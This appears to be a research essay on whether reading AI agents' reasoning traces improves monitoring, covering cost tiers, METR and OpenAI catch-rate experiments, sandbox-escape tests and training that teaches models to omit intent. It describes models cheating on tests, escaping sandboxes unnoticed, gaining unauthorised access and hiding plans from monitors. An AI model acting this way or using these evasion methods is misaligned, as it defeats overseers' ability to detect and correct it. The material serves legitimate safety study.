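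| High | Large payments; control of infrastructure; AI safety research; tests that decide a release | Full transcripts with raw traces, kept long enough for a later investigation | A monitor on all actions and traces, before any irreversible action takes effect | Approval of irreversible steps; close reading of flagged runs, surprising results and a random sample |

A company that rents its model may be unable to do everything in the bottom row, because it often can't read the raw trace.

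The table requires more recording than Srikumar and Nguyen recommend. They advise against logging every reasoning step and tool call, and argue that a bank that did so while taking on new clients would find the cost of keeping and processing the records impractical. But the bank can't recover a trace it never stored, and it could reduce storage costs by deleting traces early. If that is still too expensive, the bank could keep complete transcripts of a random sample of runs. These would still reveal recurring faults, though probably not what happened in the one run that a client complains about.

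In the medium tier, a cheap check decides which traces get a closer reading. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that Anthropic made its misuse filters much cheaper by running a light check on all traffic and saving the expensive analysis for whatever the light check flagged. However, a monitor that reads a trace only after the actions have looked suspicious can clear a false alarm or confirm a real one, but it will miss the bad runs whose actions looked innocent. In the worked example, the 28 extra points come entirely from bad runs that the action monitor misses, so the table includes a random sample of unflagged traces. A company could also set the first check to flag more runs. If it flagged 20% of runs for a machine to read more closely, reading their traces would cost $0.04 per run, averaged over all runs, instead of $0.20, and would catch some bad runs that a check with fewer flags would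 miss.

When people read unflagged runs, they should include the kinds of cases where they expect the monitor to do badly, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends. Otherwise, a month with few or no flags could mean either that the agent behaved well or that the monitor stopped working.

Sending more actions to human reviewers doesn't always make an agent safer. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 actions and less reliable with each one after that. The test used 125 coding-agent actions, weighted towards hard cases. The safest setting sent 64% of them to the reviewer and let through 42% of the dangerous ones, compared with 57% when every action was sent. Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue rather than measuring it in people, so the simulation doesn't show how many reviews a company's staff can handle. But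 it is a reason to have machines do the exhaustive reading and keep people for the cases where their judgement matters.

The Singapore Consensus suggests relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. A record of reliability applies to a particular model with particular tools, so a company that replaces the model should go back to reading the reasoning more closely until the new model has proved as reliable.

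### When nobody knows the chance of failure

The rule depends on p, usually the number a company knows least about. If the company has found no serious failures in 10,000 runs, a standard rule of thumb puts the upper end of the 95% confidence interval at 3 in 10,000. If its inspection would have caught only about half of any such failures, the upper end is nearer 6 in 10,000. At that rate, adding traces in the worked example would break even at about $1,200. The true rate could be far lower, which would make the break-even point far higher.

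A rate measured in one setting may be useless in another. According to Geordie AI, an agent-governance vendor, UK AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 attempts at two hacking challenges, almost all of them by one model. If each came from a different attempt, the rate was about 16%, more than 1,500 times the rate in the worked example. AISI had turned off the developers' safeguards against hacking to measure the models' maximum capabilities, so this rate and an office assistant's rate of misbehavior can't be used to predict each other.

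People may also disagree about what counts as a failure. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and label the same 125 actions. The cautious reviewer considered 45 safe, and the pragmatic one 87. Human reviewers might agree more or less than the simulated ones did, but a company can't measure p until it has defined failure.

It is often easier to rearrange the rule to find the failure rate above which inspection pays, c / (Δd × H), and then judge only whether the agent is likely to be above or below it. For an agent whose mistakes cost $50, adding traces pays only if more than about 1 run in 70 goes seriously wrong. If catching a failure would prevent a $1 million loss, the threshold is 1 run in 1.4 million. For meeting notes the answer is usually clear, and few developers could show that an agent with access to $1 million fails less than once in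 1.4 million runs. For cases in between, where a better estimate of p could change the decision, the company can estimate it by closely reading a random sample of runs.

### When the stakes rise during a run

A tier chosen before a run can turn out to be wrong. Partnership on AI gives work in a sandbox or test environment as an example of reversible action, which is reasonable if the agent stays there. The agents that acted against real people did so during a hacking test. By October 2026, UK AISI had reassessed how it designs evaluations and their environments.

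Researchers with quite different views of AI risk now agree that safety risks can arise before an AI system is deployed. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI is a normal technology whose specific risks society can identify and address. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admit that they had paid too little attention to safety risks during development and evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) likewise warns that risks now emerge earlier, while AI is still under development. The fact that an agent is only being tested is therefore a poor reason to put it in the lowest tier.

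The change can be much less dramatic. Suppose someone asks a coding agent to repair a failing test. The agent finds a password in a settings file and decides that the quickest fix is to alter the live system. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that when a failure begins with a plan that grows unnoticed, waiting for the finished code makes it harder to intervene. The larger plan may appear in the trace several steps before the agent acts on it, and catching it there keeps H high because nothing has happened yet.

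A company can reduce this problem by choosing the tier according to what the agent's permissions let it reach, regardless of its assigned task. It can also move a run to a higher tier when something changes, such as the agent obtaining a new password or contacting an outside system for the first time. If the company has stored the trace, the monitor can then read what led up to the change. Removing access that the agent doesn't need is often better still, because a monitor doesn't need to catch bad payments by an agent that can't reach the payment system. IMDA recommends setting such limits at the planning stage.

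### Many small harms

A task that carries little risk in one run can carry a lot when it is run millions of times. Kostis Kaffes of Columbia University argues that agents' mistakes are most threatening when they are quiet, fast and widespread. In *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong*, Kaffes adds that people may take hours or days to notice a mistake.

Suppose a shop's agent handles 10 million refunds a year and overpays 1 in 20 of them by $2, losing the shop $1 million. If the shop applies the rule to one refund at a time, the gain from adding traces is 0.05 × 0.28 × $2, or less than 3 cents, against a cost of 20 cents. But $2 is too low a value for H, because all the overpayments probably come from the same fault, and the first catch could prevent most of the later ones. If the shop ran the monitor from the worked example on 1,000 random refunds, it would find about 40 overpayments for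 about $2,000, including people's time on every flag. Reading the other 9,999,000 would add almost nothing, because the shop would already know what to repair.

Errors can also build on one another. *TrustX* scores agents separately for harm that accumulates across sessions and for risk that compounds over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* accounts for compounding by assuming that the expected harm of an unreviewed action rises with the share of actions left unreviewed. If h is the basic harm per action, c_r the cost of a review and β the strength of the compounding, the best share to leave unreviewed is (c_r − h) / (2βh), provided the result lies between 0 and 1. When h is 0.3 times c_r and β is 1.5, that share is about 78%, which means reviewing roughly a fifth of the actions. Comparing only h with c_r would favour no review.

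A reviewer who reads every run separately can still miss harm that builds up across them. OpenAI agents under evaluation in 2026 gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, after passing discoveries from one run to another. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, points out that a reviewer could understand one task and still not see how a discovery from it shaped the next. He argues that adding reviewers doesn't solve this unless somebody combines their findings into a judgement about the whole evaluation. If agents can communicate, the whole group of runs should therefore be assigned to a tier together.

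### Catastrophic losses

Under this rule, very large potential losses justify reading almost everything. Turan assigned a penalty of 1 for interrupting a safe action and 50 for letting through the most dangerous kind, and the policy with the lowest penalty sent almost everything to a person. Turan acknowledges that the 50 was a choice and that a smaller number would have changed the result.

When H is large enough, the formula gives little guidance because the choice of p becomes almost arbitrary. In the worked example, if a $10 billion disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance per run, reading traces is worth $2.80 per run, 14 times what it costs. If the chance is one in a trillion, reading them is worth about a quarter of a cent per run. Nobody has enough evidence to tell those two probabilities apart.

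Averages are also a poor guide to losses that nobody can recover from. A company with 10 million runs a year could survive a thousand losses of $7,000, but perhaps not one loss of $7 million, although the totals are the same. The company will also tend to undervalue harm to others, because it can't lose more than it has, however large the harm. Kapoor and Narayanan want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. This would lead a company to include more of the harm to outsiders in its value of H, up to the amount it could pay.

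For an agent that could cause a catastrophe, it makes more sense to set the highest acceptable risk first and then ask whether inspection can achieve it. Suppose the agent would attempt something disastrous once in a million runs, and its operator will accept no more than one disaster in 100 million runs. A monitor would have to stop 99% of the attempts. One that stops 80% leaves a risk of one in 5 million, which is 20 times too high. Reading every trace could easily save more than it costs here and still leave the agent too dangerous to run. In that case, the operator would have to remove the access that makes the disaster possible.

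## How much traces add to what actions show

Researchers can measure what a reasoning trace adds by running a monitor with and without the trace and comparing the catch rates. The comparison is fair only if both versions raise false alarms equally often. The gain of 28 percentage points in the worked example above came from such an experiment by METR. Other comparisons have found gains of 6 to 60 points, depending on the agents, the tasks, the monitor and what it could read.

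### METR's experiment

METR gave each agent a main task and a side task that it had to complete without alerting a monitor. The six main tasks included looking up the number of votes in an Austrian election and completing an exercise from a machine-learning course. The nine side tasks would take a person from about ten seconds to two hours. Some, such as counting the odd numbers in a list, were harmless. Others, such as installing a package with a known severe vulnerability, would worry a security team.

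The monitor received the main task and the transcript but not the side task, and estimated the probability that the agent was doing anything besides its assigned work. METR also ran the agents on the main tasks alone and set the threshold for each pairing of agent and monitor so that the monitor flagged 5% of these innocent runs. For one pairing with a GPT-5 monitor, the threshold was 0.12, so a run could be flagged even if the monitor rated it as probably innocent.

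METR averaged its monitors' catch rates over the runs in which the agent completed the side task. For GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, the average rose from 52% without the trace to 80% with the raw trace. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose reasoning METR could see only in summarised form, it rose from 72% to 78%.

METR has revised its catch rates for GPT-5 twice. It first published 39% and 92%, changed them to 30% and 88% in January 2026, and corrected them to 52% and 80% in July. The summary at the top of its post still gives a gain of over 50 points, which matches the earlier figures, but the latest ones give a gain of 28 points.

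Even the corrected gain is a rough estimate. Each 5% threshold depended on about six of the roughly 120 innocent runs, and METR's widest confidence intervals spanned around 50 points. METR could collect visible reasoning only on main tasks that were already public, and at OpenAI's request it used only OpenAI models to read GPT-5's traces. The 52% and the 80% therefore come from somewhat different tasks, and perhaps from different monitors. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because all the monitors did better against agents with visible reasoning when METR kept only the runs that every monitor could process.

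METR gives two possible reasons for the small gain against Claude. The monitors had only summaries, and they already caught Claude often without them. The high starting point may not fully explain the small gain, because traces removed 28 of the 48 points that monitors were missing against GPT-5 but only 6 of the 28 against Claude. METR warns, however, that the two agents' results are not directly comparable because they come from different sets of runs. If the gain were 6 points instead of 28, the break-even loss in the worked example would rise from about $7,100 to about $33,000.

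### Cheating on coding tasks

OpenAI had earlier made a similar comparison using misconduct that nobody had asked for. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) describes how GPT-4o was used to look for cheating by a stronger model, then OpenAI's most advanced, while that model was being trained. The stronger model had to write code that passed a set of tests. During training, two tricks spread to nearly every kind of task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the program skip them.

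When GPT-4o saw only actions and outputs, it caught 40% of the cases of the first trick and 80% of the second, or 60% overall. When it also saw the trace, it caught 93% and 97%, or 95% overall. About 81% of the action-only monitor's flags were for one of the two tricks, compared with 77% for the monitor that read traces. For every 100 cases of the tricks, the action-only monitor therefore flagged about 14 other runs, and the monitor that read traces flagged about 28. Some of these other runs probably contained real cheating of a different kind, which the researchers counted as errors. Because the two monitors had different false-alarm rates, the 35-point gain isn't directly comparable with METR's 28-point gain.

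Baker and colleagues counted the tricks with a simple text search of the actions, so the actions contained enough evidence to identify every case they counted. But the search worked only because they already knew what to look for. The monitor, GPT-4o, had only a general instruction to look for cheating and skipped tests, yet it found the second trick before the researchers did and the first at about the same time. Traces seem especially useful for discovering kinds of misconduct that nobody has described yet. Once somebody has described one, a scanner may be able to find other cases from actions alone.

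In a separate experiment with a less advanced model, the monitor read only the trace. Its catch rate approached 100% as the model learned to cheat more openly. The researchers had not yet trained the model against the monitor, and such training can change what a model writes.

Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Terminal Wrench*. They instructed Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to pass automatic tests without solving the tasks as intended. They collected 3,632 successful cheats and 2,352 honest runs on 331 command-line tasks. GPT-5.4 then rated how suspicious each run looked, reading the cheats in three versions.

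The table gives the catch rate at a 5% false-alarm rate and the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen cheating run gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| What the judge read | Catch rate | AUC, all agents | AUC, Claude Opus 4.6 | AUC, Gemini 3.1 Pro | AUC, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning and actions | 82% | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
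| Reasoning reworded to remove explicit mentions of hacking | 62% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Actions and their results only | 44% | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

The catch rate nearly halves, although AUC falls only from 0.97 to 0.92. AUC averages over every threshold, including many that would produce too many false alarms to be practical. An organisation choosing a monitor should therefore ask for its catch rate at a false-alarm rate the organisation can handle.

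The 38-point gap between the first and last rows may overstate what reasoning adds, because the full transcripts still contained the instruction to cheat, as Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) point out in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*. A classifier that used only the words in the first two actions reached an AUC of about 0.97, so the judge may have recognised the instruction more than the cheating. The second version, which removed the instruction, beat actions alone by 18 points.

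That smaller gain of 18 points could be too low or too high. The rewording removed the explicit admissions that make a candid trace useful, which would make the figure too low. But Belenky and colleagues found that about a third of the reworded runs still referred to the agent's assigned role as a cheat, which would make it too high. The action-only version also left out all the agent's messages, so some of the gain may come from commentary that was never private reasoning.

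Belenky and colleagues also trained a much smaller detector on a cleaned version of the data. It caught 83% of the cheats at a 5% false-alarm rate when it could read the agent's reasoning, while a version trained only on the task, actions and results caught 23%. In a sample of 500 runs that included 167 cheats, the detector that read reasoning caught 143 and the action-only detector caught 74. Running both would have added little, because the action-only detector caught only seven cheats that the other missed and wrongly flagged 43 honest runs that the other had cleared.

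### How much the actions give away

The table also shows that traces matter more for some agents than for others. GPT-5.4's cheats were the easiest to detect in every version, while Gemini's became much harder to detect without its reasoning. Bercovich and colleagues conclude that models cheat in different styles, some of which are more visible in their actions. A company that changes its model may therefore need to measure again how much traces help, even if the agent's job stays the same.

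How much traces add also depends on the task. In METR's experiment, the strongest monitors almost always caught side tasks that required a lot of visible activity. For example, a GPT-5 monitor caught nearly every agent that installed and ran a program for finding security weaknesses. When it missed a side task, the agent had usually done most of the task in its reasoning. An agent that counts the odd numbers in a list can do all the work in its reasoning, so that its actions show only a single digit. METR doubts that even a very capable monitor could reasonably be expected to notice this from actions alone.

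*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly reports that traces improved detection when an agent revealed its side task in its reasoning but not in its tool calls. The researchers still based their main results on actions, because traces may be missing or unfaithful.

An overseer can therefore rely on actions much more safely to catch an agent deleting a database than to catch one deliberately failing a test or recommending the weaker of two suppliers for a hidden reason.

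A trace can reveal things that a catch rate doesn't measure. An agent's commands and edits may show that it did something invalid but, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes, they may not show whether it knew that it was exploiting a weakness in the test. This matters because an agent that misunderstood its instructions needs clearer ones, whereas deliberate cheating is a reason to examine the agent's other results.

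The trace can also expose a failed attempt. If a run's finished code and actions look acceptable but its trace describes an attempt to exploit the test, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests using that run to improve detection. METR's catch rates don't reflect this benefit because they cover only runs in which the agent completed its side task.

A harmless-looking trace is much weaker evidence than an incriminating one. If an agent takes a suspicious action and its trace doesn't explain it, the trace may be incomplete or misleading, so an overseer shouldn't clear the run on that basis.

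### Whether the task requires written reasoning

Researchers often test whether traces are faithful by adding a hint to a question. Suppose a model normally answers B, but switches to C when a note in the question suggests C. If the trace argues for C without mentioning the note, many studies count it as unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that this test is too strict because it assumes that a model's internal computation can be translated neatly into a step-by-step account, and so treats any omission as making the account false.

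How much the omission matters depends on what the overseer wants to know. If the question is whether the hint influenced the answer, the trace omits the fact the overseer needs. But a monitor checking whether an agent plans to disable a company's backups may need only one revealing sentence, even if the trace omits much else.

Omissions also seem to be less common when the model needs its trace to complete the task. *Claude, GPT, and Gemini All Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) reports that a Google DeepMind paper by Emmons and colleagues found traces more faithful in such cases. In July 2025, *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, described a test in which the hints varied in difficulty. When models could follow the hint easily, 14% to 19% of their behaviour counted as unfaithful. When they needed several steps of computation to use it, none did. The digest adds that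 in stress tests, models struggled to evade monitors without substantial help.

These results fit the argument by Korbak and colleagues that a model has to write out a long series of dependent steps. A model can copy a suggested answer without writing anything about it, but if it must first decode the hint, its intermediate results will probably appear in the trace. The same argument may help explain UK AISI's finding that many traces didn't mention the cheating in those runs, since taking an obvious shortcut requires little planning.

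Traces should therefore add most when misconduct takes long planning and least when it is quick and opportunistic. The boundary depends on how much a model can work out without writing. OpenAI found that this amount increases when models' underlying ability to predict text improves, and after some changes to their architecture. So a model may not need to plan a task in writing even if its predecessor did.

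### The quality of the trace and the reader

A summarised trace may omit the remark that a monitor needs, as in the sales example. METR's Claude result is consistent with this loss but doesn't prove it. A better test would give the same monitors raw and summarised versions of the same traces, so that the agent, its actions and the difficulty of the side task stayed constant.

The monitor also has to interpret what it reads correctly. METR found that monitors able to complete longer tasks were generally better at catching agents. Weaker ones sometimes overlooked a command that was obviously unrelated to the assigned task. Others described the strange action accurately but classified it as a normal part of the work. More evidence won't necessarily correct that mistake of judgement.

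Traces can be too long for older monitors to process. In METR's experiment, 23% of the transcripts were too long for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 8.7% were too long for DeepSeek R1, mostly because they included reasoning. More text can also make the relevant evidence harder to find, so a monitor may do better with a well-chosen part of a trace than with all of it.

But a monitor doesn't have to be as capable as the agent. In Baker and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o caught cheating by a model that was a much better programmer, and the still weaker GPT-4o mini also caught some of it. Understanding a plainly written plan to skip the tests is much easier than writing code that would pass them.

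Traces aren't always so plain. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested whether monitors could tell from an agent's reasoning that the agent was leaking a secret. The test used 1,995 calls to gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, and hid the reasoning from the point where the secret appeared. One monitor, Jev, had an AUC of 0.60, and another, GPT-5-nano, had 0.36, worse than guessing. A probe, a simple detector trained for the purpose, scored 0.93 on the same reasoning tokens. The reasoning therefore contained a strong signal that neither monitor found in the text.

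Brodsky (2026) reported in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* that such reasoning can also mislead a monitor, especially when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

### Staged misconduct and the real thing

In most of these experiments, researchers told the agent to misbehave. An agent following such an instruction has an obvious reason to discuss it in its trace, while an agent acting on its own initiative may not mention where the idea came from. METR's agents often discussed their side tasks openly, and METR had not trained them for the experiment or tried to get them to conceal their reasoning. The gain from reading traces could be smaller with an agent that was careful about what it wrote.

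But a careful agent might also choose less suspicious actions, which would make an action-only monitor less effective. If its actions lost more of their warning signs than its trace did, the trace would add more than it does in staged tests. None of these experiments shows which would lose more.

The training run that Baker and colleagues studied avoids part of this problem, because the model found the tricks without being told to cheat. But their catch rates cover only two tricks, which the researchers had already discovered and could find by searching the code. They report finding few cheats that the monitor missed, but acknowledge that this is anecdotal.

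Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, says that agents in recent incidents left significant evidence in their traces, logs and other records, which made their misconduct much easier to notice. This is evidence that agents can reveal a great deal outside staged tests, but it doesn't show how much the traces added to what the logs would have shown anyway. Incidents that left no evidence might also never have come to light.

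The experts UK AISI consulted for its 2026 report *Loss of Oversight* were divided on whether evidence is meaningful when it comes from honeypots, situations that give a model a tempting opportunity to misbehave while researchers watch. A model that recognises the trap may behave differently from one that believes the opportunity is real, so neither its good behaviour nor what it writes about the opportunity is easy to interpret.

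The false-alarm rates may not hold in a company either. METR set its thresholds using innocent runs on a handful of tasks. A company's agents do much more varied work, and some of it will look suspicious even though nothing is wrong. A threshold that flagged 5% of innocent runs in the experiment could flag a much larger share in the company, and raising it to reduce false alarms would lower the catch rate.

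The experiments also go out of date quickly. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025, and Taylor and colleagues have since found that some properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than they expected. A company that needs a reliable figure would do better to measure the gain from traces on its own agents. It could collect past failures, add some constructed ones, and run its monitor on them with and without traces, with both versions set to the same false-alarm rate on ordinary work.

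The company would need a fair number of bad runs. If it tested each version on a separate set of 100 and got METR's catch rates of 52% and 80%, the 28-point gain would have a margin of error of about 13 points. With 400 in each set, the margin would be about six points. Testing both versions on the same runs would usually make the estimate more precise, and would let the company read the cases caught only with the trace.

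## Whether traces will stay readable as models change

The benefit measured from reading traces on this year's model may not hold for next year's. A newer model may learn to do more work without writing it down, so the passage a monitor needs never exists. It may also get better at choosing what it writes and leave that passage out. UK AISI and OpenAI both tested for these changes in 2026 and found them.

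### What UK AISI measured

Taylor and colleagues tested how much models can do without a trace by having them answer maths problems without writing out any steps. They rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. Earlier models had reached only about 6 minutes.

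Part of that jump may not be real. *Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay on OpenAI's safety documents for the model, reports that UK AISI estimated 30 minutes when Astra was released and warned that the model might have seen some of the problems in training. The essay adds that Astra's general ability would have suggested only 5 to 9 minutes. But even if remembered problems accounted for half of the 40 minutes, Astra's time would still be more than three times that of the earlier models.

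UK AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their traces. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still struggled to do it over tens of thousands of words. The test doesn't show how often models would omit content without being told to.

In a third test, UK AISI told models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched what they did but not what they wrote. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. A newer model, which UK AISI identified only by the code name DERWENT, escaped unnoticed in 32% of its attempts. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

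These results broadly match what UK AISI predicted in May in *Loss of Oversight*, which identified more than twenty ways oversight could degrade. The paper described traces as the most informative signal for monitors but under significant pressure, and action-only monitoring as a minimum level of oversight when harmful actions are obviously incriminating. The sandbox test suggests that this minimum can fall too, at least for simple actions.

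The forecasts are hard to score more precisely. In May, "likely" meant a 55% to 75% chance that a problem would reach a given severity before AI research was fully automated. Nobody knows when that will be, so seven months of results can't prove such a rating right or wrong. The speed of some declines did surprise Taylor and colleagues. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, but 凤凰网 reports that the institute saw no sign of the trend reversing by itself.

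### OpenAI's two proxies

In November 2026, OpenAI studied the causes of these changes. It used two proxies for monitorability that are easier to measure. The first is what a model can do without written reasoning. The second, which OpenAI calls controllability, is how well a model can follow instructions about what to write in its trace.

The first proxy gives a rough upper limit on the misconduct a model could carry out without any relevant reasoning in the trace. The second indicates whether a model could leave something out while still using the trace for other work. Neither shows what a model will do. A model with excellent control over its trace may have no reason to hide anything. If a task is easy enough to do without written reasoning, even a model with poor control may leave no evidence.

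To measure the ability to predict text, which increases what a model can do without writing, OpenAI used the model's perplexity before reasoning training. For a text of N tokens, perplexity is

**perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))**

A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and the purpose is to lower perplexity. Developers therefore can't easily avoid this cause of weaker monitorability without giving up some of the progress they want.

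Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could make models better able to control their traces. This result was less reassuring than the one OpenAI had published in March. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tested 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks. The tasks combined problems from existing benchmarks with instructions about the trace, such as using only lowercase letters, avoiding certain keywords or adding a given word to every sentence.

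The models complied with the instruction in 0.1% to 15.4% of their traces. They often wrote in the trace that they were breaking it, then kept breaking it. Telling them that someone was monitoring them raised their scores only slightly. Larger models did somewhat better, but control declined when models reasoned for longer. It also declined with reinforcement learning. One small open model lost more than 90% of its score during training on maths.

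Six months later, the figures for OpenAI's own models were very different. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%, according to system-card figures quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. Tomek Korbak, who worked on both OpenAI studies, wrote that Astra's control over its traces had grown during reinforcement learning, unlike that of earlier models. Across several generations, this control was also closely correlated with what models could do without a trace.

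The March result on training therefore seems not to have carried over to the largest models. But OpenAI had rightly warned that it didn't know why control was low or whether it would stay low. It had also cautioned that writing in lowercase is only a stand-in for concealing a plan. The 60.9% figure shows that Astra can follow instructions about its trace much better than its predecessors, but not that it would hide misconduct 60.9% of the time.

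Prompts could make Astra's traces less useful to a monitor looking for hacking, but prompts asking for more useful traces had no apparent effect. A company therefore can't count on restoring lost evidence by telling the model to write everything down.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on problems with automatically checkable answers can make traces more monitorable, probably because the model's responses become less varied and it attends more to the prompt. The benefit nearly disappeared when the training problems were very hard, and allowing longer reasoning during training could reduce it even as performance improved. Developers train the strongest models on long, hard tasks, so those models may benefit least.

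The same study found that traces were consistently less monitorable on harder test problems. This is in tension with Korbak and colleagues' argument that hard tasks force models to reason in writing. Both can be true, because a model may write at length about a hard problem and still be hard to monitor.

### How training can teach a model to omit its intent

Developers can also damage traces by trying to improve them. Suppose a model attempts a hard coding task 100 times during training. It earns a reward of 1 if its code passes the tests and 0 if it fails, and it can pass by cheating. The developer then adds a monitor that reads the traces and sets the reward to 0 whenever a trace reveals a plan to cheat.

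| What the model does | Attempts | Reward without the monitor | Reward with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the task honestly | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Tries honestly and fails | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheats and writes down the plan | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheats without writing down the plan | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Reinforcement learning commonly compares each attempt's reward with the average and makes the better attempts more likely. Without the monitor, the average reward is 0.40, and open and silent cheating both score 0.60 above it. Training therefore encourages cheating but does not discourage the model from writing about it. With the monitor, the average falls to 0.10. Open cheating now scores slightly below average, while silent cheating scores 0.90 above it, the same as an honest solution. If the task is too hard for the model to solve honestly, training can reward only silent cheating.

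After many rounds, the monitor would flag almost nothing, and the developer might conclude that the cheating had stopped. In Baker and colleagues' coding experiments, a small amount of training against the monitor made the agents behave better. With more training, the agents still cheated at a significant rate but no longer revealed their intent in the trace.

Reading a trace doesn't have this effect by itself, because it leaves the reward unchanged. The effect depends on how the developer uses a flag. If the developer repairs the faulty test, neither kind of cheating earns a reward any more, and the model still has no incentive to write misleading traces. But a developer who deletes flagged runs from the training data, or trains several versions of a model and keeps the one with the fewest flags, selects for clean-looking traces, though less strongly than if flags lowered the reward.

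In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that since its first reasoning model, OpenAI has tried not to base training rewards on traces. Pachocki adds that this is becoming harder because models now mix their reasoning with tool calls and with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those calls and messages.

A developer can change a model's traces by accident, even without ever grading them. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways this happens. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may start to produce safe-looking traces too. Also, because a model generates each token from the text before it, a safe-sounding trace makes a safe-sounding answer more likely, so rewarding the answer also reinforces traces of that kind. The researchers tested a remedy for each problem, and the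 two together gave a better combination of monitorability and performance than ordinary training.

OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded traces while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* concluded that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. This fits Baker and colleagues' result, in which the damage came with heavier training.

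Some training pressure on traces may be justified. The Frontier Model Forum notes that grading a model's reasoning step by step has been proposed as a way to make models safer. Future research might show that the gain in safety is worth some loss of monitorability. A developer who took that view would need other evidence that the model was behaving well, because the model's traces would no longer be independent of the training they were supposed to check.

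### The dispute over Astra

Just before Astra's release, people argued about whether OpenAI had designed a model that would think less in writing. The Information first reported the story in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*. The technique was recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes passages in which The Information said that the technique made models reveal less of their thinking, though this wasn't necessarily a significant problem in Astra.

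A looped transformer sends each token through some of its layers several times instead of once before the model writes anything. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…*, reports that this design can match a standard model's performance with 50% to 90% less computing power.

How much this affects monitoring depends on the number of loops. Suppose a model has 100 layers and runs 20 of them four times. Each token then passes through 160 layers instead of 100. The original model could perform a chain of up to a million layer steps by writing a 10,000-token trace, so 60 more steps per token would replace very little of the trace. With thousands of loops, the model might hardly need a trace.

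OpenAI monitors Astra's traces, so Kahn's description of looped models as producing no readable text except the final answer can't be true of Astra. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka points out that reusing layers doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning. Reusing layers lets a model do more computation before each token, so the model may need fewer tokens, but a larger ordinary model would have the same advantage.

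OpenAI disputed the reporting. Pachocki wrote that the depth of computation in Astra was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and that monitoring was becoming harder for reasons that did not depend on architecture. OpenAI told Axios that Astra wrote out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this was not intentional (*AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026).

Some critics were reassured about Astra but not about what might follow. Before Pachocki's statement, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had written that the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the effects of advanced AI, thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low but warned that other companies might go further, and he asked Pachocki to help set an industry-wide standard. Constantin (2026) noted in *Astra appears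 to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had himself co-written the 2025 paper asking developers to report changes of this kind.

OpenAI's documents show that Astra was harder to monitor, whatever the cause. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its traces, and that it could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to. Astra's traces are also shorter, which leaves less to read, but this explains only part of the difference. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a finding that monitorability was lower "across most output token lengths", even for a monitor that also saw actions. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports from the system card that, in one evaluation, just mentioning a monitor could make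 Astra shorten its trace disproportionately.

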